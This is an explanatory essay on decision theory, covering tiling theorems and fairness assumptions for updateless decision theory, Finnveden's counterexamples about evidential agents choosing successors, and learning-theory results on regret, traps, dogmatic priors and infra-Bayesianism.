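Theorem 3 offers no guarantee when its assumptions fail, but it is still useful for diagnosis. If a UDT 1.0 agent strictly prefers to rewire itself, at least one of those assumptions must be false in its case. A theorist can check each one, asking, for example, whether the agent expects a reward for the rewiring itself or doubts that it will follow its own procedure later.

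Passing a sanity check should raise our confidence in a theory more when fewer bad theories would also pass. Suppose a sound theory is certain to pass and an unsound one passes with probability *f*. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the theory is sound by 1/*f*. The odds rise by a ninth if nine in ten unsound theories would pass, and tenfold if one in ten would. A more restrictive assumption leaves fewer cases in which a bad theory could go wrong, so it tends to raise *f*. This is a good reason to agree with Demski that broader sanity checks are better.

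Theorem 2 is a weak check by this standard, because any procedure that takes the action it rates highest would pass under the same assumptions. Demski and colleagues similarly complain that the coordination assumption "plays too large a role". Theorem 3 is a better check because its proof depends on what the agent knows about its own procedure.

A theory can also pass the check and still give advice that we don't want to follow. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* grants that UDT tiles and that this seems desirable, but expresses uncertainty about whether to adopt it. One worry is that Omega might keep coming back to demand another $10 on the same coin toss. A tiling theorem would show at most that an agent that pays every time is content with its own decision procedure, not whether it should keep paying.

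### Pricing an assumption

Demski's view also changes how one responds to a counterexample. Demski says the natural next step is to ask which assumption would rule it out, and "how unfortunate it is to need those assumptions", whereas in many arguments a counterexample to a general claim settles the matter.

He did this with the commenter's counterexample, though he admitted that he had not yet analysed it fully. He thought that excluding it would require assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. He considered this a big assumption, but also the kind he expected to need to justify UDT. It resembles the fairness assumption, because acting on a decision made now and acting on a circuit installed earlier are two ways of carrying out the same policy. He concluded that a counterexample of this sort "doesn't significantly wound the spirit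 of UDT".

There is no formula for how much an assumption should count against a theory, but Demski's work shows what he considers. One factor is whether competing theories need the assumption too. Every tiling theorem seems to need some form of fairness, so requiring it does not put UDT at a disadvantage. Another is how much of the conclusion the assumption already contains, which is why assuming Policy Coordination counts so heavily against a theory.

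Later work can also weaken or remove a restrictive assumption. For example, the follow-up paper described in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* no longer assumes that self-modifications always work, which Demski considers an incremental improvement. An assumption that seems likely to be removed in this way counts less against a theory than one that nobody knows how to weaken.

Finally, whether to keep the assumption depends on what would be left without it. Demski suggested to the commenter that dropping it might lead to a useful generalization of UDT, or might leave theorists "stuck in a quagmire" where they can't say anything useful. Keeping the assumption would be a mistake in the first case, but in the second, dropping it would make the theory more realistic and leave it with no results.

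Calibration is a good example of an assumption that causes problems whether we keep it or drop it. A decision problem is calibrated for an agent if the probabilities it gives the agent match the frequencies that result when that agent is put into the problem. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski concedes that this isn't always realistic, since agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances and Bayesian updating does not guarantee that they will become calibrated. But he thinks there is something wrong with judging a decision theory by how it performs when given false information. If an agent believes that Omega's coin is fair when it always lands heads, its losses reflect its beliefs and are very little evidence about its decision procedure. Demski would therefore give up calibration only if he could replace it with "more realistic learning-theoretic guarantees" about when an agent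 comes to understand the problem it faces.

He describes the general method in a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*. The aim is to prove that desirable properties of a system tile under assumptions that are as reasonable as possible, and then to sanity-check what happens when those assumptions "aren't precisely true". (Here the sanity check is the second step. In the earlier discussion, it was the theorem.)

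When an assumption is only nearly true, the mathematics can sometimes help with the second test as well. For the robot that earns one cent for real soldering, Fine-Grained Fairness fails by exactly one cent. If the other assumptions of Theorem 3 hold, every later line of its proof still holds with the extra cent added, so the robot can gain at most one cent by modifying itself. When an inspector pays a fortune for installing a different procedure, the same calculation gives a bound too large to be reassuring, and one has to examine what the agent would do.

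In his research statement on *Abram Demski*, his profile page at the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski applies this method to arguments that an AI system is safe. He says nobody can prove absolute safety without assumptions, but researchers need to keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously into an argument. He accepts some simplifications at first "for the sake of progress" and aims for increasingly realistic models. In his own work, this has meant giving less priority to perfecting decision theory. He now studies trust between learners that update on what they observe, which he considers incrementally closer to what happens in AI companies.

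### Protecting a theory with assumptions

The obvious worry is that this method could rescue any theory. Let *D* be any decision procedure, and assume that an agent using *D* never encounters a reason to abandon it. Then it follows that *D* tiles. If we can answer every counterexample with an assumption that rules it out, no counterexample will ever count against a theory.

CDT recommends rewriting itself before Newcomb's problem because the rewrite will affect a prediction. That reason disappears if we assume that nobody can predict the agent. A defender of CDT could then try to prove that CDT tiles in worlds without predictors, and claim that it had passed its sanity check.

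Demski can reply that CDT would need more assumptions than UDT 1.1. CDT would need both the assumption about predictors and a fairness assumption, because an inspector who pays agents to stop using CDT would give a CDT agent a reason to do so even if she predicted nothing. UDT 1.1 needs only fairness, within the formal framework that Demski and colleagues set up, so it passes a broader check, which includes Newcomb's problem. The assumption tailored to *D* is the worst of these, since it excludes every awkward case just for being awkward for *D*. This reply is less clear-cut for UDT 1.0, which also needs assumptions about coordination.

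He can also point out that when the theorem excludes a case, someone still has to work out what the agent would do in it, as part of the second test. A causal decision theorist who sets predictors aside, for example, eventually has to show that CDT behaves sensibly when they exist.

In Demski's essay, an imaginary critic raises a sharper version of the worry. It concerns an assumption that limits cross-branch entanglement, the extent to which the payoff in one possible course of events depends on what the agent would do in another. The critic says that if you build such a limit into an agent's prior, you must explain why reality has the same limit, "or else you're simply advising people to be delusional". Demski concedes for the moment that reality does not rule out cases that exceed the limit. In a footnote, he defends the assumption as a way to study learning and compares it to assuming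 that there are no traps.

This defence works well for the theorist, who can assume for the sake of a proof that there are no traps, without believing it. It works less well when the assumption concerns what the agent believes, as Policy Fairness does. An agent built to satisfy Theorem 1 would need a prior on which the world is fair, and in an unfair world, any harm the agent suffers from that false belief counts against the assumption.

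The reply about the second test also has a weakness. Demski's standards for the test are "somewhat reasonable" and "somewhat sanely", and he doesn't say in the discussion how to apply them. A theory's defenders could protect it by being generous about what counts as reasonable, just as they could by choosing a convenient assumption. People can also disagree about how serious a drawback it is to need a given assumption. The commenter guessed that Demski's assumption would defeat the counterexample, but did not want to rely on it in practice.

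## The objection that the assumptions exclude the cases that matter

Fairness assumptions seem harmless when the cases they exclude involve inspectors who pay agents to rewrite themselves. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, the commenter who argued that UDT probably does not tile had in mind a case where nobody inspects the agent or rewards or punishes it for how it thinks.

The case depends on correlations between decisions. Here, an agent's choice correlates with another agent's if supposing that it will act a certain way makes it expect the other to act in the corresponding way. Neither has to affect the other. For example, two pupils who learned long division from the same faulty textbook will tend to make the same mistakes, so a pupil who finds an error in her own homework learns something about the other's. Evidential agents take such correlations into account when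 they choose, and so do agents using UDT as Demski and colleagues formulate it.

An updateless agent uses the same prior on Monday and Tuesday, so it never changes its mind because of something it has learned. But Monday's decision whether to bind itself and Tuesday's decision how to act are separate, and under that prior they may correlate with different facts. Monday's agent then has a reason to stop Tuesday's agent from acting on correlations that Monday's decision does not share. The commenter took this argument from Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, where it concerns EDT, and thought it also applied to UDT.

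### Alice's choice of successor

Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the two successors then play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each successor can be either "defect-bot", which never pays, or an agent that follows an updateless version of EDT and decides using its parent's prior. Alice is almost certain that two updateless successors would act alike, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose one. But she does not regard her own choice of successor as evidence about Bob's choice, or about what any successor will do.

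An updateless successor would pay. It calculates that paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, and that refusing is worth almost nothing, because an updateless successor of Bob's would then refuse as well. Alice considers only what her own choice is evidence for. Her choice of successor is not correlated with whether she receives Bob's $10, so her probability *q* of receiving it is the same whichever successor she deploys. The updateless agent is therefore worth $10*q* − $1 to her and defect-bot is worth $10*q*, so she deploys defect-bot. Although Alice follows EDT, she reasons here as a causal agent does in Newcomb's problem.

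If Bob reasons the same way, they both deploy defect-bot and get nothing, while two updateless successors would have earned them $9 each. Alice would instead deploy the updateless agent if doing so raised her probability that Bob had deployed one by more than ten percentage points. Finnveden suspects that, in general, an evidential agent wants its successor to cooperate based on the parent's correlations rather than the successor's.

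Finnveden needs technical assumptions too. He distinguishes two ways agents might cooperate without causal influence on each other. They may be so alike that each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, or one may predict the other and respond to the prediction. He excludes the second with a "no prediction" assumption and also assumes correlations arise only because the agents may be following similar algorithms. He notes that if Alice and Bob could see each other's successors, the updateless agent would be a much better choice of successor than defect-bot.

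The distinction helps explain why fairness seems so natural in Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. Omega responds to what the agent would do, so it treats a robot forced to pay by a circuit the same as one that would pay anyway. When two agents merely resemble each other, nobody examines their behaviour. One agent's choice is evidence about the other because of how the agent reached it, so the same movement forced by a circuit need not be evidence about the other agent.

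### The counterexample in the terms of Theorem 3

A constructed example shows which assumption the argument is directed against. An agent will later have the chance to cooperate with a distant agent that it can neither observe nor affect. Cooperating will lower the agent's utility by 2, and the distant agent's cooperation would raise it by 10. The agent's prior gives the distant agent a 0.9 probability of cooperating if the agent's later self cooperates and 0.4 if it defects. The later self therefore values cooperating at 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 and defecting at 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent expects it to cooperate.

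Now suppose that the agent can bind its later self to defect, and that this early choice is not correlated with what the distant agent does. The distant agent then cooperates with probability 0.9 whether or not the agent binds itself. Leaving the later self alone is worth 7. Binding it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the agent keeps what it would have given up by cooperating, so it strictly prefers to modify itself.

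Fine-Grained Fairness would rule this out. Under this assumption, a self-modification is worth as much as pretending to make it and then acting in the same way. The agent must therefore value binding itself to defect as though its later self had freely chosen to defect, which is worth only 4. The other assumptions of Theorem 3 all hold, so the disagreement is only about Fine-Grained Fairness. The binding changes a single later response, and the agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0 and therefore cooperate. Cooperating is both the best later action taken alone and the later half of the best joint plan.

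Fine-Grained Fairness fails here by 5, the difference between 9 and 4. The calculation that showed the soldering robot could gain at most one cent therefore shows that this agent can gain at most 5. It actually gains 2, and neither figure is negligible in a game where nothing is worth more than 10.

The example assumes no correlation for the early choice, which is extreme. Let *d* be the amount by which binding itself lowers the agent's probability that the distant agent cooperates.

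| Correlation of the early choice (*d*) | Value of leaving the later self alone | Value of binding it to defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 |

Fine-Grained Fairness requires the early choice to have the same correlation as the later one, as in the last row. But the agent already has no reason to bind itself when *d* is 0.2. In general, if the agent gives up *c* to cooperate and cooperation brings in *b*, the two selves disagree in this way only when the later choice's correlation is above *c*/*b* and the earlier choice's is below it. If the agent had given up 0.1 instead of 2, an early correlation of 0.01 would have been enough to keep it from binding itself.

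The same conflict can arise without a second agent. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses a parasite that causes discomfort and also makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so EDT recommends against it. We can add that the parasite affects people's choices only when they have a kitten in front of them. On Monday, an evidential agent can sign up for a compulsory petting session on Tuesday. Signing up is not evidence of the parasite, so the agent does it, although it would refuse to pet the kitten if it still had the choice on Tuesday. Fine-Grained Fairness requires signing up to be as bad a sign as petting the kitten freely, which is false in this case.

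Everitt and colleagues study agents that are part of the world they reason about. In their model, a hidden state of the world can influence all of an agent's actions, and each action has its own probability given that state and everything that has happened so far. The model does not require an early action to be as informative about the hidden state as a later one. The paper attributes time inconsistency, in which an agent makes a plan and later departs from it, to bad planning by an agent that wrongly anticipates its own actions. But the agent in the constructed example correctly anticipates that its later self would cooperate, and this is why it wants to intervene.

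They also find that EDT extends naturally to a series of choices in two ways, depending on whether the agent treats its next action or its whole policy as evidence. The objection applies most directly to agents that consider one action at a time, such as UDT 1.0. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, so it has no separate later decision with correlations of its own. It can still run into trouble if it believes that a policy of binding itself and a policy of pretending to bind itself are evidence for different facts. Policy Fairness excludes that belief.

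### What an evidential agent would build instead

Finnveden argues that the agent EDT would turn itself into, which he calls "son-of-EDT", would not be updateless EDT. An updateless successor picks the action *x* with the highest expected utility given "the successor picks *x*", whereas Alice wants the *x* with the highest expected utility given "I install a successor that picks *x*". Both calculations use her prior, but only the second leaves out correlations that began with the successor. The agent that CDT would build similarly depends on when its parent rewrote itself.

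Such a successor would still have to work out whom to help, and the answer is surprising when correlations run in only one direction. In Finnveden's example, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks that if she acts in a certain way, Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to do the corresponding thing. Bob thinks the same about Carol, and Carol about Alice, but nobody sees a correlation in the opposite direction. This could happen if each had already seen evidence of what one of the other two did and knew nothing about the third.

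Alice should send money to Carol, who sees a correlation with Alice's choice, although Alice sees none with Carol's. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, and if she pays Carol, the corresponding act for Bob is to pay Alice. This is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to her. If she paid Bob instead, the corresponding act for him would be to pay Carol, which does nothing for Alice.

The same reasoning determines what Alice should find out. Suppose that, for ten cents a question, each of them can learn whether one of the three correlations is perfect or absent, with both equally likely. If Alice pays Carol only when her own correlation with Bob is perfect, Bob's corresponding policy is to pay Alice only when his correlation with Carol is perfect. Alice then gains only 15 cents on average, less than if she had asked nothing. Her gain rises to 90 cents if she instead asks whether Carol's correlation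 with her is perfect, and pays only if it is. Bob's corresponding policy is then to pay Alice only when Alice's correlation with him is perfect, which is the only case in which her choice affects what she expects from him.

Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent would want its successor to keep investigating who could influence the parent in this sense, and to change whom it helps accordingly. The successor must not use the parent's actual choice as evidence in that investigation. Once it takes Alice's choice as given, nothing Carol does can change the probability of that choice, so Carol's influence appears to be zero and the reason to help her disappears. Under the no-prediction assumption, evidence that isn't an effect of the parent's action doesn't cause this problem, because it can raise or lower the estimate of Carol's influence but doesn't change it on average.

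He calls the conclusion about whom to investigate "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it. But when the correlations are the same in both directions, the advice is ordinary. Two people who might benefit from cooperating will both pay for evidence about whether their correlation is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile, provided the evidence is cheap enough.

This work partly answers Demski's question of what theorists could say without the assumption. Finnveden can say whom the successor would help and what it would investigate, but he doesn't know what algorithm it would use. His results also concern the successor of an *evidential* agent in a world without prediction, while a generalized UDT would also have to handle Newcomb's predictor and Omega.

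### A programmer and a machine a thousand years later

In his first answer to the counterexample, Demski said that binding oneself early and deciding later differ only in what Yudkowsky calls the "ritual of cognition", not in policy. He therefore treated equal correlations as a kind of fairness assumption. The commenter doubted that correlations are equal in practice. Suppose a person is deciding whether to program a self-improving AI system to take a certain action. A thousand years later, the resulting superintelligence could make the same decision for itself, using a computer the size of Jupiter. The commenter guessed that the person's decision would correlate mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the machine's mostly with those of other superintelligences, and said it would be "a big deal if that wasn't true".

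If this guess is right, Finnveden's argument implies that the programmer would not want the machine to make sacrifices for distant superintelligences merely because its choices correlate with theirs. But she might want it to help the beings whose choices correlate with her own, even if the machine's own reasoning would not favor doing so.

In his reply, Demski asked what would be left of UDT without the assumption, and described such assumptions as sanity checks. He did not dispute the commenter's guess.

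His earlier point that the assumption is a kind of fairness is reasonable, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true. The distant agent in the constructed example doesn't punish the first agent for how it thinks, or even know that it exists. Fine-Grained Fairness excludes the example only because it also applies to what an agent takes its own choices to be evidence for. When two agents cooperate because they are alike, their choices are correlated because of how they compute them. It is hard to rely on this fact to explain why the later self should cooperate, and then treat it as irrelevant when the earlier self considers binding the later one.

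The commenter's argument shows that UDT 1.0 does not tile without some assumption about correlations, because it describes a coherent set of beliefs under which UDT 1.0 would modify itself. But it doesn't show that a sensible agent would have those beliefs. As the commenter acknowledged, the thousand-year case rests on an intuition. It is also far more extreme than the case of a robot that uses the same program to make one decision on Monday and another on Tuesday.

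Even in the thousand-year case, the programmer's choice could correlate indirectly with what distant superintelligences do. Many of them presumably had makers who faced the same decision, and if she leaves her machine free to cooperate, that may be evidence that other makers did too. In Finnveden's example, Alice believes that her choice is not evidence about Bob's. A programmer would need a reason to believe the same about other programmers, particularly if cooperation requires little sacrifice, so that even a weak correlation would justify it.

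### Evidence about correlations

The commenter said that it would be "super interesting" to see a proper defence of the claim that the assumption typically holds in practice. Fine-Grained Fairness, which Demski and colleagues published seven months later, does not contain one. The table above suggests that a weaker claim would be enough for many purposes. A defender of UDT would only have to prove that the early and late correlations usually fall on the same side of the ratio of cost to benefit, not that they are equal.

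Some of the evidence would be ordinary facts about how agents work. In Finnveden's example, Alice learns whether Bob uses an algorithm like hers or a very different one. For self-modification, one would compare how an agent decides to bind itself with how it would decide later. One could have existing programs choose both in advance and at the time, and count how often each kind of choice matched the choices of other programs. A large gap between the two counts would support the commenter. The result would apply only to the programs tested, and would be weak evidence about a future superintelligence.

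Other disagreements would remain even if Alice knew everything about both algorithms, because she might not know how to work out from those facts the probability that Bob cooperates if she does. Finnveden points out that this uncertainty is logical, or even philosophical, and that standard Bayesian methods handle it badly. He also mentions a view on which correlations are just each agent's own probabilities. On that view, there may be no fact for the programmer and the commenter to discover, and Fine-Grained Fairness becomes a constraint on which priors an agent may have.

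*Operationalizing FDT* considers a more objective measure, which would define the dependence between algorithms by the information shared by heuristic arguments about them. It would work even for someone who already knew all the relevant facts, without an artificial state of ignorance. The paper still suggests checking that the results match an intuitive notion of logical causation. If they do, the two sides could apply the measure to an early decision and a late one, and would have something to compare besides intuitions.

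A defender of UDT could also avoid the counterexample by having the agent ask what would follow if its own algorithm had produced a different output, rather than how likely the distant agent is to cooperate *given* its own choice. A distant agent with a similar but different algorithm might then be unaffected. If so, the later self would defect anyway, and the earlier self would have no reason to bind it. But *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* treats this defection as an argument against this version of the theory. Realistic agents are similar but not identical, and conditional probabilities allow them to cooperate reliably where these counterfactuals do not.

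## The view from learning theory: weaken the assumptions until the guarantee is realistic

Both sides in the dispute over Fine-Grained Fairness start with an agent that already has beliefs about what its choices are evidence for. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy thinks decision theorists take too much for granted here. EDT requires the agent to have a probability distribution, CDT requires a network of physical causes, and functional decision theory requires a network that also includes logical dependences. The theorists then argue about how the agent should use its model, and seldom ask whether it could have learned such a model from experience.

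Kosoy wants a decision theory to come with a proof that an agent following it will learn to act well in a wide range of environments. Such a proof needs assumptions, but she treats an unrealistic one as a defect to repair, by weakening it and proving the result again. She mostly studies repeated problems, because repetition is the simplest way to give an agent evidence. (In a repeated Newcomb's problem, she notes, almost any reasonable learning algorithm ends up taking one box.)

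### Regret

The simplest setting is a row of slot machines. In each round a gambler picks a machine, and the payout depends only on which machine it is. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the standard definition of the gambler's expected regret over *N* rounds:

Regret(*N*) = *N* × *b* − (expected total reward over the *N* rounds)

Here *b* is the average payout of the best machine. Suppose one machine pays 60 cents a round on average and another pays 40. A gambler who always plays the worse machine has a regret of 20 cents times *N*, or 20 cents per round however long she plays. Regret per round vanishes if Regret(*N*)/*N* approaches zero as *N* grows, so she can keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

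A well-known algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", achieves this. It takes each machine's average payout so far, adds a bonus that is larger for machines it has seldom played, and plays the machine with the highest total. The gambler is then either playing the best machine or soon finds out that her estimate was too optimistic. With *K* machines and payouts between −1 and 1, UCB's regret after *N* rounds is at most 8√(*KN* ln *N*) + 3*K*. For two machines, this bound is 0.34 a round after ten thousand rounds, 0.04 after a million and 0.005 after a hundred million. No algorithm can avoid regret on every set of machines, because each has some set on which its regret is at least √(*KN*)/10.

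A class of environments is learnable if a single way of choosing actions makes regret per step approach zero in every environment in the class. (For an agent that discounts future rewards, regret must approach zero as the agent becomes more patient.) Tiling does not require this. A robot that wrongly believes the world is fair satisfies Theorem 1 even though it misses a bonus for rewiring itself, but the missed bonus counts toward its regret.

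### Realizability

UCB's guarantee covers only environments that behave like slot machines. More generally, realizability requires the true environment to be in the class for which the theorist has proved that regret vanishes.

An agent that is part of its world cannot expect to meet this condition. An exact hypothesis would have to describe the whole world, including the agent, and the agent cannot store a model larger than itself. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large. Self-reference is also an obstacle, because if one of the agent's hypotheses correctly predicted everything, including the agent's next action, the agent could look up the prediction and do the opposite.

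Low regret within the class implies nothing about how the agent behaves outside it. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* demonstrates this with an agent that has a good action and a bad one, and expects the world to behave like a slot machine. The agent plays the bad action as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1. Once the pattern breaks, it plays the good action forever. A slot machine is unlikely to alternate for long, so on average the agent makes fewer than three bad choices and its regret is tiny. But if observations in the real world always alternate, the agent plays the bad action forever.

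The essay acknowledges that this agent is contrived, but a more natural one can also go wrong. Suppose an agent believes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and always guesses the side that has come up more often. The coin actually lands in runs that keep doubling in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the side that has just been coming up accounts for about two thirds of all tosses, so the agent keeps guessing it until the other side catches up. The agent is wrong on about a third of the tosses forever, whereas someone who guessed the last result again would be wrong once per run.

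Theorists have a few positive results without realizability. The essay describes a sequence in which every second bit is the same and the others follow no computable pattern, so no computable hypothesis fits the whole sequence. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI relies on, nevertheless learns to predict the regular bits. Nobody knows whether it still succeeds if those bits are only usually the same.

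### Traps

An agent may be unable to learn the truth safely even if the truth is among its hypotheses. Suppose the agent could be in either of two environments and has no evidence about which. In the first, choosing action A on the first day earns it nothing forever, and choosing B earns it 1 every day forever. In the second, A and B are reversed.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent chooses A. Its regret per day is *p* in the first environment and 1 − *p* in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more, however long the agent lives. No agent can make regret vanish in both environments, so the pair is not learnable.

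Theorists therefore assume that there are no traps. One version is that the environment has finitely many states and the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Another is that life consists of separate episodes that each start afresh. According to the essay, death is the most obvious sign that neither version holds in the real world.

### Optimal by one's own prior

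A Bayesian agent still has a best choice when there are traps. If it gives the first environment a probability of 0.9, it should choose B, which it expects to earn 0.9 a day. B ruins the agent in the second environment, but choosing it was still optimal under the agent's own prior. How reassuring this is depends on the prior.

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that optimality of this kind can mean very little. They study AIXI, whose prior favours environments with shorter programs. Program length depends on the programming language. For predicting a sequence alone, the language hardly matters, because changing it alters the number of errors by at most a constant. But AIXI also has to act, and Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of language can then determine everything it does.

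Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*, which can be built for any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing". It uses an environment that matches the agent's ordinary expectations while the agent obeys the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent disobeys. The dogmatic prior gives this environment weight 1/(1 + *ε*) and the ordinary prior weight *ε*/(1 + *ε*), where *ε* is a small positive number. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that disobeys can expect at most *ε*/(1 + *ε*), which is less than *ε*. With *ε* = 0.01, the agent will do nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than 1% of the maximum.

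Experience never corrects this agent, because as long as it obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior predict exactly the same observations, so their relative probabilities stay fixed. This happens even though realizability holds, since the mixture still gives positive probability to every computable environment, including the true one.

In another of their examples, the agent has a finite lifetime and believes that the world scrambles its actions with a random key as long as that lifetime. Every action then looks equally good, so every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter call this prior unnatural because it contains no program shorter than the agent's lifetime. One could similarly call the dogmatic prior unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural programming languages. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", and mention that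 extra exploration can reduce the problem.

### Exploring until something breaks

Extra exploration can make an agent optimal in a limited sense. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that explores more when it expects to learn more. If Inq does not look too far ahead, it is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every computable environment it eventually does as well as anything could *from the position it is in*. This is a much weaker guarantee than vanishing regret. An agent that has fallen into a trap satisfies it easily, because nothing it could do from there would be any better.

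Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this weak guarantee is dangerous. They assume that the true environment never gives the agent a way to get close to the maximum reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes impossible for it to bring about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. For an agent with wide powers, such a restriction would be a great loss of ability.

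To see why, suppose the agent tries a dangerous course of action a hundred times and then gives it up. Consider a second environment identical to the true one, except that the hundred-and-first attempt brings maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two. If it is in the second environment, it does worse than it could for as long as it refuses to try again. The definition requires it to do well in *every* computable environment, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt carries a one in a thousand chance of destruction, the agent has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand attempts.

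One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. Not testing it was a failing by the definition of asymptotic optimality. AIXI may also stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable.

They propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It lets the mentor choose the action when it expects to learn enough, and otherwise acts on its own beliefs. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent gives positive probability to the mentor's actual policy, and the agent's safety depends on the mentor avoiding traps. They also describe an earlier, stronger result by Kosoy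 for a simpler world. An agent that copies only what it has seen the mentor do has finite regret if the environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them, and the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Mentee is a way of coping with traps. *Infra-Bayesianism* is Kosoy's main attempt to do without realizability. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a *set* of environments. The agent assumes only that the true environment is in the set, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the set.

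Kosoy introduces this way of choosing with Daniel Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people will pay less for a ticket that wins $100 if a ball drawn from the second urn is red than for the same bet on the first urn, and likewise for black. No single probability of red explains both preferences, because the red and black tickets for either urn are together sure to pay $100. But suppose someone thinks only that the probability of drawing red from the second urn lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and values each ticket by its worst case. Each ticket for the second urn is then worth $40, compared with $50 for the first.

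The same rule can guide a repeated choice. A courier earns $1 for each parcel that arrives on time, and every morning she chooses between a bridge and a tunnel. Her hypothesis is that the chance of arriving on time varies with conditions she cannot predict, within these limits:

| Route | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Tunnel | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A Bayesian courier who considers every value in each range equally likely would expect 60 cents from the bridge and 55 from the tunnel, and would take the bridge. The infra-Bayesian courier compares the lowest values, 30 cents for the bridge and 50 for the tunnel, and takes the tunnel. If her hypothesis is true, she will earn at least 50 cents a day on average, even if other drivers study her habits and try to get in her way.

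She also has to learn which hypotheses are true, so we need a new definition of regret. For a hypothesis *M*, let *v*(*M*) be the best average reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew only that *M* was true. For the courier this is 50 cents. Then

Regret(*M*, *T*) = the maximum, over all environments allowed by *M*, of [*T* × *v*(*M*) − expected total reward over *T* rounds].

A learning guarantee means that this regret, divided by *T*, goes to zero as *T* grows, for every hypothesis in the class. If the courier also considers the hypothesis that the bridge is always at least 80% reliable, and that hypothesis is true, her average earnings must rise to at least 80 cents. As Appel and Kosoy point out, an agent with low regret against every hypothesis will do at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

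Realizability becomes much easier to satisfy in this form. A hypothesis can describe one regularity and leave everything else open, so the agent doesn't need a complete model of the world or of itself. Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The planners know that residents make a fairly constant number of leisure trips, but can't predict how many will be to the beach and how many to the cinema. Drivers may even change their plans because of the lights. If the planners treat the split as unknown and learn only the total, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of days.

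In return, the agent gets a weaker guarantee. Suppose the bridge is reliable on 90% of days, but the courier has only her original hypothesis. She can take the tunnel forever, forgo at least 30 cents a day and still have no regret by this definition. Comparing an agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight instead would allow no useful guarantee, because that kind of regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode in a family of environments that Appel and Kosoy cite.

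The class must still contain a true hypothesis, and there must still be no traps. An ordinary environment counts as a set with one member, so the two environments with actions A and B are still unlearnable.

### Recent regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy improve on two earlier bounds, one for slot-machine problems in which *Z* unknown numbers determine the agent's hypothesis, and one for tasks of *T* separate episodes, each with *H* steps, *S* possible states and *A* possible actions. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and some factors that the old and new bounds share.

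| Setting | Earlier bound on regret | Appel and Kosoy's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear slot-machine problems | *Z*²√*T* | *Z*√*T* |
| Separate episodes | *H*²(*SA*)^(1/3) *T*^(2/3) | *H*√(*S*³*AT*) |

With a million times as many episodes, the earlier bound on regret per episode falls by a factor of 100 and the new one by a factor of 1,000. (The improvement in *H* comes entirely from a stricter limit on rewards.)

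Their algorithm predicts by running an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's odds depart from what the hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true hypothesis therefore cannot keep profiting forever, so the odds must eventually fit what that hypothesis allows.

Another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the agent's reward. Without this bettor, the agent could keep overestimating its reward indefinitely. For example, if a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the actual reward is always 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but still too high.

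Appel and Kosoy also nearly settle which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn, if learning means that regret grows no faster than *T* raised to some power below 1. They measure how much regret an agent risks from hypotheses it can barely distinguish from its current beliefs. If this risk shrinks fast enough as the agent's beliefs become more precise, and the agent can predict accurately enough, the class is learnable. If the risk shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can learn the class. But their algorithm for episodes is too slow to run in practice, and they leave open whether a fast one could match its bound.

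### An agent that touches the stove

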